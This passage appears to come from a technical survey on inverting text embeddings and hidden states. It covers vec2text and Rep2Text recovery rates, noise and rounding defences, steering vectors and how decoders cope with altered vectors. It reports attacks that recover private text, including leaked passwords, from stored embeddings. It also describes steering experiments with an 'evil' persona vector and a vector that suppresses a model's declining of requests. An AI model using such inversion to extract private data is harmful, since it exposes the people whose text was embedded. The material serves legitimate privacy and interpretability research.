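| Climate-Fever (climate claims) | 73.4 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Natural Questions | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
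| BioASQ (biomedical) | 127.4 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| TREC-News | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

Several of the newer scores are far lower. The reproduction suggests that Morris and colleagues may have used other versions of the decoder with more training, and it reports that some of their samples contained only 90 texts.

Length and subject vary together in this table, so it is hard to tell which one lowers the scores. MS MARCO and Climate-Fever are the most useful comparison, because their texts have nearly the same average length and only MS MARCO supplied training text. Their BLEU scores in the reproduction differ by 3 points. At around 127 tokens, every collection scored below 15. Length therefore seems to matter more than subject for this decoder, at least in ordinary English prose.

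An embedding of 1,536 numbers at 16 bits each holds 24,576 bits, and 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 take about 2,100, so the embedding has enough room for a text of that length. The encoder may still have discarded wording that its training didn't require it to keep, and these experiments can't show whether recovery errors come from that loss or from a weak decoder.

Decoders can also recover text without ordinary meaning. The ada-002 decoder recovered 36% of weak leaked passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of strong ones from their embeddings. The strong ones were also the longest, at 11 tokens on average. The GTR-base decoder recovered none of them.

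### Noise and rounding

Morris and colleagues proposed protecting stored embeddings by adding random noise. The database stores e + λε instead of the embedding e, where each coordinate of ε comes from a standard normal distribution and λ sets the strength of the noise. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* found the best compromise at λ = 0.01, where document search still worked and vec2text largely failed.

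If a GTR-base embedding has length 1, the noise has a length of about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28, and the noisy vector has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original. In the 2023 tests, vec2text's guesses also had a similarity of 0.96 to the target after one correction. That puts them about 0.28 from the target, so half of the difference that guides the corrector at that stage would be noise.

Most of the information probably survives the noise, however. Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are 0.14 apart. Noise at λ = 0.01 spreads over 768 directions and typically moves a vector by only 0.01 along the line between those two. Someone given both texts could still pick the right one by checking which embedding is closer to the noisy vector. Noise of this strength makes the text hard to find, but it removes the information only where different texts have nearly identical embeddings.

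The 2025 study also rounded GTR-base embeddings to 8 bits per number. BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on a collection of debate arguments and from 35.9 to 27.3 on Quora questions. The standard search-quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.005 on each of five collections.

This effect is surprisingly large for such a small change. Rounding 768 numbers to 8 bits typically moves a vector by no more than 6% of its length, and usually by far less, whereas the noise moves it by 28%. An earlier reproduction by Zhuang and colleagues, which used a different rounding method, also found that rounding weakens vec2text. The direction of the effect is therefore credible, but its size needs an independent check.

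Rounding each value to 8 bits leaves 6,144 bits per embedding, many times what a 32-token text requires. A decoder trained on rounded embeddings might therefore recover much more, as the 2025 study warns. The decoder it tested was trained only on unrounded embeddings.

### Newer commercial embeddings

Elaasar and Lopes trained new inverters and correctors for three embedding models on 8.8 million web passages from MS MARCO, then tested them on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives exact matches.

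| Category | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These rates are much lower than 92%, even for GTR-base, although most of the texts were probably shorter than 32 tokens. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five correction steps, used no beam search, and tested on text from different sources than the training passages. Their figures show what an attack using little compute can recover, and a stronger attack might recover more.

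With 800 texts per category, chance in the selection of texts can't explain the gap between 11.1% and 24.5% on general instructions, but it could easily explain the gap between 6.0% and 7.0% on code. Each decoder also comes from a single training run, and another run might change the ranking.

Exact matches rise with the number of coordinates, which is lowest for GTR-base and highest for text-embedding-3-small. However, this pattern comes from three models that differ in many other ways. It does not hold for BLEU on paraphrased instructions, where GTR-base scored 24.4 and mistral-embed, which has more coordinates, scored 13.8.

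Nobody tested how often a decoder would be right without a useful embedding. Many health questions follow a template such as "What are the symptoms of", which a decoder can complete partly from patterns it learned in training. The high rate for health-related instructions may come from this regularity, and it is weak evidence about how well a decoder would recover clinical notes.

### Decoding a last-token state

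Reward models built on language models commonly compute their score from the hidden state of the last token. *Rep2Text* decodes text from this kind of state, so it is closer to reward modelling than work on search embeddings is.

A small two-layer network, the adapter, converts the state into several vectors like the token embeddings a language model takes as input. It scales each vector by a learned factor and adds the original state to it, so the state also passes directly through the adapter. A second language model, the decoding model, then receives these vectors with a short prompt and writes the text in one pass, without a correction loop.

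The researchers trained the adapter on 640,000 passages from Wikipedia and left the decoding model unchanged. Training the decoding model as well raised word overlap by only 0.03. The adapter worked best when it produced as many vectors as the text had tokens, which requires knowing the text's length.

The next table shows how recovery changed with length. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap of single words between the original and decoded texts, and ROUGE-2 measures the overlap of pairs of neighbouring words. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how well the decoded text preserved the original's names and topic. All scores range from 0 to 1.

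| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Names | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

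The decoded text preserves the topic much better than the wording. A ROUGE-1 of 0.30 at 256 tokens doesn't mean the decoder recovered 30% of the content, because any two long English passages share words like "the" and "of". ROUGE-2 is less affected by these shared words, and its value of 0.07 suggests that the decoder recovered almost none of the original phrasing.

To measure how well a decoder could score on 16-token texts just by writing typical Wikipedia prose, the researchers trained one on states paired with unrelated passages. Its token F1 was 0.09, compared with 0.48 for a decoder trained on the correct pairs, so most of what the normal decoder recovered at this length must have come from the state. A similar control for 256-token texts would be useful, but they don't report one.

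Decoding quality also depended on the layer, and the best layer differed between models. For 16-token texts in Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-1 was 0.48 at layers 10 and 15 but 0.40 at layer 30 of 32, near the top, where a reward model would usually read its state. In Gemma-7B, the best layer tested was layer 26 of 28, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.64.

*Rep2Text* retrained Vec2text on last-token states from Mistral-7B and tested both methods on texts of up to 32 tokens. Vec2text did worse than one might expect.

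| Test text | Method | ROUGE-1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Rep2Text | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | vec2text, first guess | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Wikipedia | vec2text, 50 corrections | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Clinical summaries | Rep2Text | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Clinical summaries | vec2text, first guess | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Clinical summaries | vec2text, 50 corrections | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Fifty rounds of correction did not improve the results, although the same loop had raised exact matches on GTR-base embeddings from almost none to more than half. The loop relies on small differences between vectors corresponding to small differences between texts. Embedding models learn to place related texts close together, but a language model's last-token state serves to predict the next token, so a guess closer to the original wording does not necessarily have a closer state.

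Both methods were trained only on Wikipedia, so the clinical summaries were outside their training domain. On these summaries, vec2text lost more than half of its word overlap. Rep2Text lost little overlap, but its output could still include invented details, such as an implausible body mass index.

Part of Rep2Text's advantage may come from its larger decoding model. It used a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, while Vec2text used T5-base. Rep2Text argues that size is unlikely to explain the gap, because a 3-billion-parameter Llama model decodes at least as well as the Qwen model. But even the Llama model is more than ten times the size of T5-base, and Rep2Text tested nothing smaller.

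### Decoding with fewer examples

The decoders described so far all learned from hundreds of thousands or millions of texts paired with their vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes two later methods that need fewer pairs in advance, or none.

ALGEN (Chen et al., 2025) starts with a decoder that the researcher trains on public text to invert a local embedding model. A linear map then converts vectors from the target model into vectors of the local model, which the decoder turns into text. Fitting the map requires only a small number of target vectors, each paired with the local model's vector for the same text. A researcher with access to the target encoder can create these pairs by embedding the same sentences with both models.

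Zero2Text, by Kim and colleagues (2026), needs no previously collected vectors and no trained decoder. A general language model proposes sentences, and the target encoder embeds some of them. The method uses each resulting vector to improve a linear map between the local and target embedding spaces, then uses the map to score further proposals. Because it relies on these queries, it fails if the target encoder is unavailable.

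Both methods would suit cases where training a full decoder is too expensive. However, Raelijohn and colleagues compare the requirements of such methods, not their accuracy on a common test, so the comparison doesn't show how much recovery accuracy is lost by using less data.

### What a vector can hold and what it usually holds

Recovering a long text from a single vector can fail because the vector is too small or because the encoder doesn't store the text in a usable form. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured the first limit in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* by leaving out the encoder. For each text, they adjusted a single input vector until an unchanged language model predicted the text from that vector.

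A text counted as recovered if at least 99% of its tokens were correct. Llama-3.1-8B recovered 1,568 tokens of a book from one vector of 4,096 numbers. For sequences of random words, the maximum was 792 tokens.

The difference comes from the language model, which can predict much of a book without help. To remove that contribution, Kuratov and colleagues computed how many fewer bits the model needs to encode the text once it has the vector:

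information gain = bits needed without the vector − bits needed with it

The vector supplied roughly the same amount of information for books and random words, with average gains of 4,866 and 4,541 bits. At 16 bits per number, it can hold 65,536 bits, so the model used about 7% of its capacity. That is still enough for far longer texts than vec2text or Rep2Text can recover.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can score 99% and still fail to reproduce the text on its own. Kuratov and colleagues measured their 99% with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens at every step, whatever it predicted. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, so one early mistake affects everything after it. In one set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.1% with teacher forcing and 0.4% without, because the few errors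 fell almost entirely on the first two tokens.

Tarasov and colleagues then changed the procedure to extend the text one token at a time, continuing only while the model reproduced all of it. With this procedure, Llama-3.1-8B perfectly reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens in free generation. The large capacity is therefore real, and only slightly smaller than originally claimed.

The resulting vectors are of little use except for reproducing their text. When Tarasov and colleagues placed one before a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell even though the prompt also contained the original text. On tasks where the model had to write its answer, performance collapsed almost completely. The optimisation had found a vector that makes the model output certain words, not one that represents their meaning.

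An encoder, by contrast, computes an ordinary embedding in one pass, and nobody adjusts it to suit a decoder. Badger measured how much text can be recovered from such a vector. It froze a small transformer trained on next-token prediction, took its last-token state for inputs of 512 tokens, and trained a decoder of similar size to regenerate the input. The decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right. With states from an untrained transformer it got 4.7%, so training the language model had added almost nothing that this decoder could use.

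Transformers of the same size trained to regenerate their input (autoencoders) yielded 33.5% under the same procedure, so vector size can't be the whole explanation. Badger concludes that language-model embeddings contain relatively little information about the input.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Training an autoencoder shapes its vectors so that a decoder can decode them, so success with those vectors doesn't show that the same decoder would find information stored in a less convenient form. The decoder recovered almost nothing from the untrained transformer, even though the injectivity theorem also applies to that model in exact arithmetic. The 5% figure measures how much a small decoder could extract on a limited budget.

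The figure also fits with Rep2Text's better results on short texts. Badger's inputs were 32 times as long as the 16-token passages, and a token counted as correct only in its original position, so one missing word could make all the following tokens count as wrong. Rep2Text's ROUGE-2 was 0.07 at 256 tokens, which is consistent with Badger's finding that little of the wording is recovered. Answers in preference data can easily be that long, so a decoder working from their last-token states would have to make up most of the wording.

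## Vectors that no text produces

Altering an embedding almost always produces a vector that no text maps to. By the injectivity theorem, at most one text maps to each vector, so the encoder has an inverse, but it is defined only for vectors that texts produce.

### Finitely many texts in a continuous space

There are finitely many token sequences up to any fixed length, and an encoder maps each one to a single point in a continuous space. The embeddings of these texts therefore form a finite set, which has zero volume in that space.

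If we add noise that has a density, such as Gaussian noise, to an embedding, the resulting vector has probability zero of being the embedding of any text, including the original. This is because the set of all text embeddings has zero volume, and the probability of landing in a set is the integral of the density over it, which is zero when the set has zero volume. Noise without a density can land on a text's embedding. In the toy map, noise that adds (1, 0) to the embedding of "the cat slept" half the time will land exactly on the embedding of "the dog slept" half the time.

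A midpoint between two embeddings involves no random noise, so the randomness has to come from the model's parameters θ, as in the proof of injectivity. Let a and b be the two source texts, c a third text, and r the last-token state. The midpoint matches c where

h(θ) = ‖½r(a) + ½r(b) − r(c)‖² = 0.

This function is real-analytic, so one parameter setting with h(θ) > 0 is enough to show that the settings that produce a match have zero volume. When a and c end in different tokens, one such setting makes every layer pass its input through unchanged, gives the last token of c a non-zero vector u, and gives every other token and position the vector 0. Then r(c) is u, while the midpoint is either 0 or u/2. If the last tokens are the same, position vectors or an attention head can separate the texts, as before. So under the theorem's conditions, the midpoint of two texts' states almost never equals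 the state of a third text.

The gaps exist because text is discrete. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a layer of the form x + f(LN(x)), with f continuous and LN layer normalisation, can output any vector if its input can be any vector. A one-dimensional version shows why. Layer normalisation keeps its output bounded, so f(LN(x)) is bounded too, say between −3 and 3. For any target y, the layer's output is below y when x is less than y − 3 and above y when x is greater than y + 3. The output is continuous, so it must equal y somewhere in between. GPT-style transformers consist of such layers, so for any hidden state, some sequence of input vectors produces it. But a prompt can use only the vectors of vocabulary items, and the required input vectors will almost never be among them.

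Computers store vectors with finite precision, which complicates the argument. At 16 bits per number, there are about 10^19,728 storable vectors of 4,096 numbers, far more than there are texts of 32 tokens, so nearly all of these vectors still match no text of that length. But rounding removes noise much smaller than the rounding step, which restores the original embedding. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so beyond a length of about 3,860 tokens there are more possible sequences than storable vectors, and counting alone no longer shows that any vector lacks a text.

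### The nearest text

A vector can miss every text by 0.001 or by 10, and no text produces it in either case. In the toy map, (2.001, 2) has no source, but "the dog slept" is an obvious way to decode it. It is therefore more useful to ask which text comes closest. For an altered vector v and an encoder φ, the nearest-text problem is to find the text x that minimises

‖φ(x) − v‖.

If the encoder normalises its output, this text also has the highest cosine similarity to v.

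The toy map now also includes "the kitten dozed" at (1.4, 2.5) and "slept of the the" at (1.6, 1.5). The table shows four ways of altering the embedding of "the cat slept", which is at (1, 2).

| Altered vector | Distance moved | Nearest text | Distance to that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 2.1) | 0.14 | the cat slept | 0.14 |
| (1.4, 2.4) | 0.57 | the kitten dozed | 0.10 |
| (1.6, 1.6) | 0.72 | slept of the the | 0.10 |
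| (−0.5, 2.0) | 1.50 | the cat slept | 1.50 |

The first vector decodes to the original text, which adds nothing to a training set. The second decodes to a different, sensible sentence, which is what someone making new training data wants. The third decodes to a meaningless string. Its distance of 0.10 from the vector doesn't show that it is meaningless, because the kitten sentence is equally close to its own vector. A search restricted to sensible sentences would return "the dog slept" for the third vector, at a distance of 0.57.

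The fourth vector moved furthest and still decodes to the original. Write e for the original embedding, δ for the shift and c for the embedding of another text. The other text is closer to the altered vector only if

2δ · (c − e) > ‖c − e‖².

The nearest text therefore changes only if the shift moves the vector far enough towards another text. Random noise in hundreds of dimensions has only a small component in any one direction, so modest noise often leaves the original text nearest. Taking the midpoint between two texts' vectors shifts one halfway towards the other, which makes the two sides of the inequality equal, so both texts are equally near.

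Meaningless strings are hard to avoid in a complete search because there are so many of them. With Llama 3's vocabulary, there are about 2^543 sequences of 32 tokens. At 3 bits of entropy per token, only about 2^96 of these are plausible text. An encoder might place the rest far from ordinary sentences, but nothing guarantees this. Nobody can search that many sequences in practice. Trained decoders mostly avoid gibberish because they write text like their training examples, although there may be another string whose embedding is closer to the target vector.

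### Hidden states altered by steering

The best-studied altered vectors come from steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states while it runs in order to change its answers. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether any prompt could produce the resulting states. At each position in one layer, steering replaces the state r with

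r̃ = r + λv,

where v is the steering vector and λ its strength. A common way to compute v is to average the last-token states of prompts from two contrasting sets and subtract one average from the other. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait.

If v is random and has a density, Mishra and colleagues' result follows from the noise argument. A vector computed from the model's own states needs a separate proof, because it depends on the same parameters as the states it might match. They treat the squared distance between a steered state and another prompt's state as a real-analytic function of the parameters, and construct parameter values for which it isn't zero. The steered state therefore almost surely differs from every state that a prompt produces. They also show that if a vector is chosen to make one steered state equal another prompt's state, the two sequences almost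 surely differ at the next position.

Like the injectivity theorem, these proofs need a smooth activation function and random initialization. The result for averaged vectors also assumes that each contrasting set has at least two prompts, that some of the prompts differ in length, and that no position has the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues write that the assumptions about lengths and tokens hold for all practical sets. But chat models usually put every prompt into the same template, so some positions have identical tokens unless one excludes the template. The constructions in the proofs also use a learned vector for each position, which the rotary models in the paper's tests don't have. These gaps don't make a match likely, and a more careful proof could probably close them.

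The experiments used three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Gemma 3 1B. For the persona tests, the researchers added a vector for the trait "evil" in each model's middle layer and ran ten questions from an existing evaluation of that trait. They set λ to 2 for Qwen and to 1 for the other two, which wrote gibberish at 2.

They first ran SipIt, the token-by-token search, on both kinds of states. It recovered the prompts from the unsteered states in all three models. On the steered states, it failed at the first token for every prompt because no token in the vocabulary produced a matching state.

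They then took the nearest token at each position anyway, and in most cases this returned the original prompt exactly. One prompt asked how to advise someone who wants to get ahead quickly in their career. Llama normally recommended setting goals and building skills, but with steering it recommended sabotaging people who get in the way. The nearest-token prompt was identical to the original question and produced the ordinary advice again, so decoding had removed the whole effect of the alteration, as in the last row of the toy table. If someone altered a response's vector to change its tone, this kind of decoding could return the response unchanged.

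The second search tested longer prompts. The researchers put between 1 and 64 worked examples before a question, each answered by the steered model, and measured how close the resulting states came to the steered ones. They describe this search mainly for a different steering vector, which stops the model from declining requests. In Llama, the states were closest with no examples and moved further away as examples were added. With 32 or 64 examples, the model's answers changed in the same direction as under steering, but its hidden states didn't match. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly.

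### What a failed search proves

SipIt's failure at the first token rules out, up to numerical error, any prompt of any length whose states match the steered ones position by position from the start. This is because the first state depends only on the first token, and the search tried every token. But the same states could still appear later in a longer prompt, after some prefix. Only the theorem supports the claim that no prompt exists at all. The 64 worked examples are one kind of prefix among a vast number, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that failing with them does not establish that claim.

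The theorem doesn't show how far a steered state is from the states that prompts produce. It also applies to a steering vector of length 0.000000001, which would change no answer. Even unsteered states can fail an exact test, because small numerical differences appeared when the researchers ran several inputs together to save time. They therefore counted a token as a match if its distance was about ten times smaller than the next-best token's. They leave to future work the question of how close a prompt can come to a steered state. For decoding, this question matters more than whether an exact match exists.

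A prompted model may also behave much like a steered one even when their hidden states differ. Mishra and colleagues write that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour, which goes further than their proof. A prompt that asks for ruthless career advice might get much the same answer as steering does, through different states. In one of their tests, Llama copied a steered answer word for word when told to, but its states at those positions still differed from the steered ones.

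### Films and users that don't exist

Text decoded from a vector can be useful even when the vector has no source text. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models*, by researchers at Google, presented an early example, a language model that describes hypothetical films. The researchers made each film's embedding from plot descriptions and reviews, and an adapter converted it into an input vector for the language model. The model learned 24 tasks, such as summarising the film or writing a negative review, using the film's vector without its title.

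A second model turned the vector for a user of a film-rating site into a written profile of that person's tastes. User vectors were built only from ratings, so that the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector predicts that user's rating of the film.

The researchers needed measures that work without an original text, and they defined two.

- *Semantic consistency* is a round trip. They embed the generated text with the encoder that made the film vectors, and compute its cosine similarity to the input vector.
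- *Behavioural consistency* tests predictions. A separate program reads a user's written profile and ranks films by how well they fit it. The researchers compare this ranking with the user's actual ratings. For a film, the program ranks users.

For real films withheld from training, 100 people could also rate the texts from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the 24 tasks.

| Task | Semantic consistency | Behavioural consistency | Consistent with the plot, human rating |
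|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Pitch for the film | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Similarities of two films | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| What a film shares with its nearest neighbour | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

For similarities between two films, the automatic scores were high, but people found the text mostly inconsistent with the plots. For nearest-neighbour films, people approved of the text even though it had the lowest semantic consistency of any task. A high score after a round trip is therefore weak evidence that a description is accurate, even when the description can be checked against a real film.

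The researchers created each hypothetical film by mixing the vector of *Forrest Gump* with that of another film. Semantic consistency remained high, but tended to be lower for points further from both films. They also moved films along directions for attributes such as "funny", which they had learned from viewers' tags. Consistency generally fell as they moved the films further. They expected both results because these points lie further from the real films on which the model trained.

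For users, by contrast, behavioural consistency rose as the researchers pushed a user's vector further in one direction. They suggest that extreme tastes are easier to predict, since a user who likes almost nothing but funny films has an obvious ranking. If so, the score rose because the test became easier, not because the descriptions improved. These users also had no real ratings, so the comparison used ratings predicted from their vectors.

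Later work applies the idea to other spaces. *SemCSE-Multi* (2025) decodes embeddings of scientific texts into short descriptions so people can explore a map of a research field. *SMOTExT* (2025) mixes the embeddings of two texts and decodes the result into a new text, on the premise that points between embeddings can correspond to plausible language.

The fluency of the decoded text depends on the space. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) decoded 101 evenly spaced points between each of 100 pairs of texts. The perplexity of the decoded text differed greatly among its four spaces. The highest perplexity in the best space was about a third of that in a space whose encoder had trained without a signal from the text generator. But fluent text can still be incoherent as a whole. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026), midpoints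 between distant texts often decoded into recognisable phrases that did not reliably fit together in meaning.

### Can a description be right without an original?

One view is that a description of a vector can be wrong even if no text produces that vector, because the vector still has properties that the description can misstate. For example, a hypothetical user's vector predicts a rating for every film. If those ratings are high for comedies and low for horror, a profile that describes a horror fan is wrong, whether or not such a user exists.

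Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, provide some evidence that models respond to such vectors in an orderly way. They replaced a word in a prompt with a mixture of the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas", which corresponds to no token. Llama 3 treated every mixture as a fruit, and its answer to whether the fruit was red shifted smoothly from yes to no as the share of "bananas" grew. When asked for the fruit's most common colour, several models answered "green" for mixtures in the middle of the range. Marro and colleagues take this to mean that the models represent a fruit between the two, but apples and unripe bananas can both be green, so the answer may only reflect what the two fruits have in common.

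The sceptical view is that too many descriptions fit the same vector. In the toy map, two sentences with embeddings at (1.5, 2.2) and (1.5, 1.8) are equally close to the midpoint (1.5, 2), so a round trip can't show which is right. The Google researchers note that hypothetical vectors have no ground truth to evaluate against.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that the nearest text can be a badly misleading guide to what vectors do. They trained sequences of input vectors to make GPT-2 Large perform a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, while keeping each vector close to a word of an unrelated text. Across five tasks and 62 such texts, the nearest words typically overlapped at least 94% with the unrelated text, and accuracy fell by less than 2%. The nearest text could read as an instruction for one task while the vectors made the model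 perform another. The researchers searched for these vectors deliberately, so the result shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common among midpoints or noisy embeddings.

Much of the disagreement depends on which part of a description one means. A film vector may determine that the film is funny and suitable for children, and a description can be right or wrong about that. The vector probably doesn't determine the hero's name, so any name in the description is invented. A decoded response in preference data could be right in the same limited sense if it keeps the quality that made people prefer the original, even though its exact wording is invented.

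For some points, a stricter test could find two real films whose midpoint lies close to a third, withhold the third from training, and compare its plot with the text decoded from the midpoint. The same test would work for responses in a preference dataset large enough to contain a real response near the midpoint of two others.

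## How accurate and noise-tolerant a text decoder must be

A text decoder that reproduces unaltered embeddings almost perfectly can still produce unrelated text when a vector shifts slightly. It can also reproduce the original text after someone has deliberately altered the vector. Turning altered embeddings into preference pairs requires a decoder that avoids both failures on texts as long as real responses.

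### A list of requirements

*vec2text with Round-Trip Translations* (2022), a paper by researchers at Google Brain, gives an early list of requirements for such a decoder. It is unrelated to the later inversion method, which is also called vec2text. The researchers wanted other programs to choose vectors from a space and a decoder to turn those vectors into sentences. They required the space to be convex, meaning that it contains the midpoint of any two of its points. Synced's news article about the paper, *Google Brain’s Vec2Text Models for Sentence Generation Excel in Universality, Diversity, Fluency* (2022), defines the four properties they asked for.

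- *Universality:* for every English sentence, some vector in the space decodes, with high probability, to a sentence with the same meaning.
- *Diversity:* each vector can decode to many different sentences.
- *Fluency:* every vector in the space decodes to valid English.
- *Semantic structure:* nearby vectors decode to similar sentences.

Universality requires that a suitable vector exists, but not that the encoder produces it. Someone who starts from an existing response also needs the encoder to produce that vector, because an error in decoding the unaltered embedding will probably affect the altered one too. Diversity conflicts with this requirement, since a decoder that words each vector in many ways will seldom reproduce the original response. The following list would be more useful for altering response embeddings.

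| Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Accurate reconstruction | Decode unaltered embeddings of new responses and compare the results with the originals |
| Tolerance of error | Add errors of the size that rounding or prediction causes, and count the texts that change |
| Small moves, small changes of meaning | Move a vector in small steps in the intended direction and have people judge each text |
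| Coverage | Repeat the first test separately for code, numbers, long answers and every other kind of text needed |
| Fluency | Have people or a language model rate text decoded from altered vectors |

A decoder that tolerates rounding errors can also undo a small deliberate change to an embedding. It should therefore tolerate errors only up to a known size, and any deliberate change should be larger than that.

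The Google Brain researchers trained a 250-million-parameter autoencoder on 400 million sentences from the web. They found that an ordinary autoencoder learns a poorly structured space of vectors for its decoder to read. They then translated sentences into another language and back to make paraphrases, added these to the training data, and report that the resulting space had all four properties. This probably worked because the paraphrases taught the model to connect a vector with a meaning as well as with one exact wording.

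### How errors add up over a long response

Suppose a decoder gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. A response of n tokens is then error-free with probability pⁿ. The last column of the table is for a preference pair of two 300-token responses.

| Token accuracy | 32 tokens | 300 tokens | 600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 72% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 74% | 55% |
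| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 94% |

At best, Morris and colleagues' vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, which corresponds to a token accuracy of about 99.7% under this assumption. At the same token accuracy, 46% of 300-token responses would be recovered exactly. In practice, accuracy also fell steeply on longer passages.

Real errors aren't independent, because a wrong token affects the tokens the decoder writes after it. At 99% accuracy, a 300-token response contains three wrong tokens on average. If they always came in runs of ten, about 74% of responses would have no errors, and the rest would each have at least one garbled phrase. So clustering leaves more responses intact than the table suggests, but damages the others more.

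Some wrong tokens are harmless, while others reverse the meaning. Suppose a 300-token answer about a wine stain contains "never use hot water" and the decoder writes "always use hot water". The mistake affects one of the 300 single tokens, two of the 299 pairs, three of the 298 triples and four of the 297 runs of four. For texts of equal length, BLEU is the geometric mean of the matching shares:

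(299/300 × 297/299 × 295/298 × 293/297)^(1/4) ≈ 0.992

The answer now gives the opposite advice and scores 99.2 out of 100. A harmless rewording of one sentence would lower the score much more. A test of a decoder for preference data should therefore count changed numbers, names and negations separately.

### Accurate but fragile

A decoder that is highly accurate on unaltered vectors may have no tolerance for noise. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe CALM, a system that generates text one vector at a time, with each vector standing for four tokens. Their first autoencoder stored the four tokens in 10 numbers and reproduced more than 99.9% of tokens correctly.

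They nevertheless found it practically impossible to train a good language model on these vectors. A predicted vector is always slightly wrong, and a small error could make the decoder write completely unrelated tokens. The training objective rewarded only reproduction, so the encoder was not penalized for placing unrelated texts next to each other.

Shao and colleagues replaced it with a variational autoencoder. For each coordinate i of the vector, the encoder now outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. The text decoder receives a random draw, zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ comes from a standard normal distribution. Training minimises

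loss = −Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | z) + β Σᵢ KLᵢ, where KLᵢ = ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²).

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is small when the decoder gives each correct token xⱼ a high probability. Because the decoder receives a different draw each time, this term stays small only if most vectors near the mean decode to the same text.

The encoder could avoid this pressure by making σᵢ tiny or placing the means very far apart, but the second term penalizes both. KLᵢ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a coordinate's distribution is from a standard normal. A coordinate with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3 has a divergence of 1.25. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.001 raises the divergence to 6.9, and moving the mean to 10 instead raises it to 50.7.

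Suppose one coordinate has to separate "cat" from "dog", with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each. If the means are −1 and 1, the boundary at 0 is 3.3 standard deviations from each mean, and a draw lands on the wrong side about 0.04% of the time. If the means are −0.1 and 0.1, draws land on the wrong side 37% of the time. Together, the two terms favour means just far enough apart that noise rarely pushes a draw across the boundary.

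The weight β balances the terms. A large β makes the space smooth but loses information about the text. When β is near zero, the noise can vanish, and the model becomes a fragile autoencoder again.

### How CALM tolerates noise

Shao and colleagues set β to 0.001, but some coordinates still collapsed, meaning their mean went to 0 and their standard deviation to 1 regardless of the text. These coordinates carried no information, and their noise disturbed the language model trained on the vectors. To prevent collapse, the loss counts each coordinate's divergence as at least 0.5, so reducing the divergence below 0.5 does not lower the loss.

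They also used dropout in two places while training the autoencoder, and switched both off afterward. They randomly removed 15% of the vector's coordinates before decoding, which forced the encoder to store information in more than one coordinate. They also hid 15% of the input tokens from the encoder, which then had to infer them from the other tokens in the group.

The new vector had 128 numbers, up from 10. The standard deviations of its noise settled at about 0.3, and the decoder still reproduced more than 99.9% of tokens at that noise level.

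A rough calculation shows why the vector had to grow. If the means of a coordinate have a variance of 1 across texts and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the coordinate can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + 1/0.3²) ≈ 1.8 bits.

Ten coordinates could then carry 18 bits, and 128 could carry 230. Shao and colleagues estimate that a token takes 15 to 18 bits, so four arbitrary tokens need 60 to 72 bits. With this much noise, the old vector would have been too small to carry them.

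By the same calculation, a vector of 768 numbers could carry about 1,400 bits, enough for roughly 80 arbitrary tokens at 17 bits each, and a vector of 4,096 numbers could carry about 430 tokens. Ordinary prose needs fewer bits per token, so noise of this strength doesn't rule out storing a whole response in a single vector, but the encoder would have to use the available space efficiently. CALM uses far more space, representing a 300-token response with 75 vectors, or 9,600 numbers.

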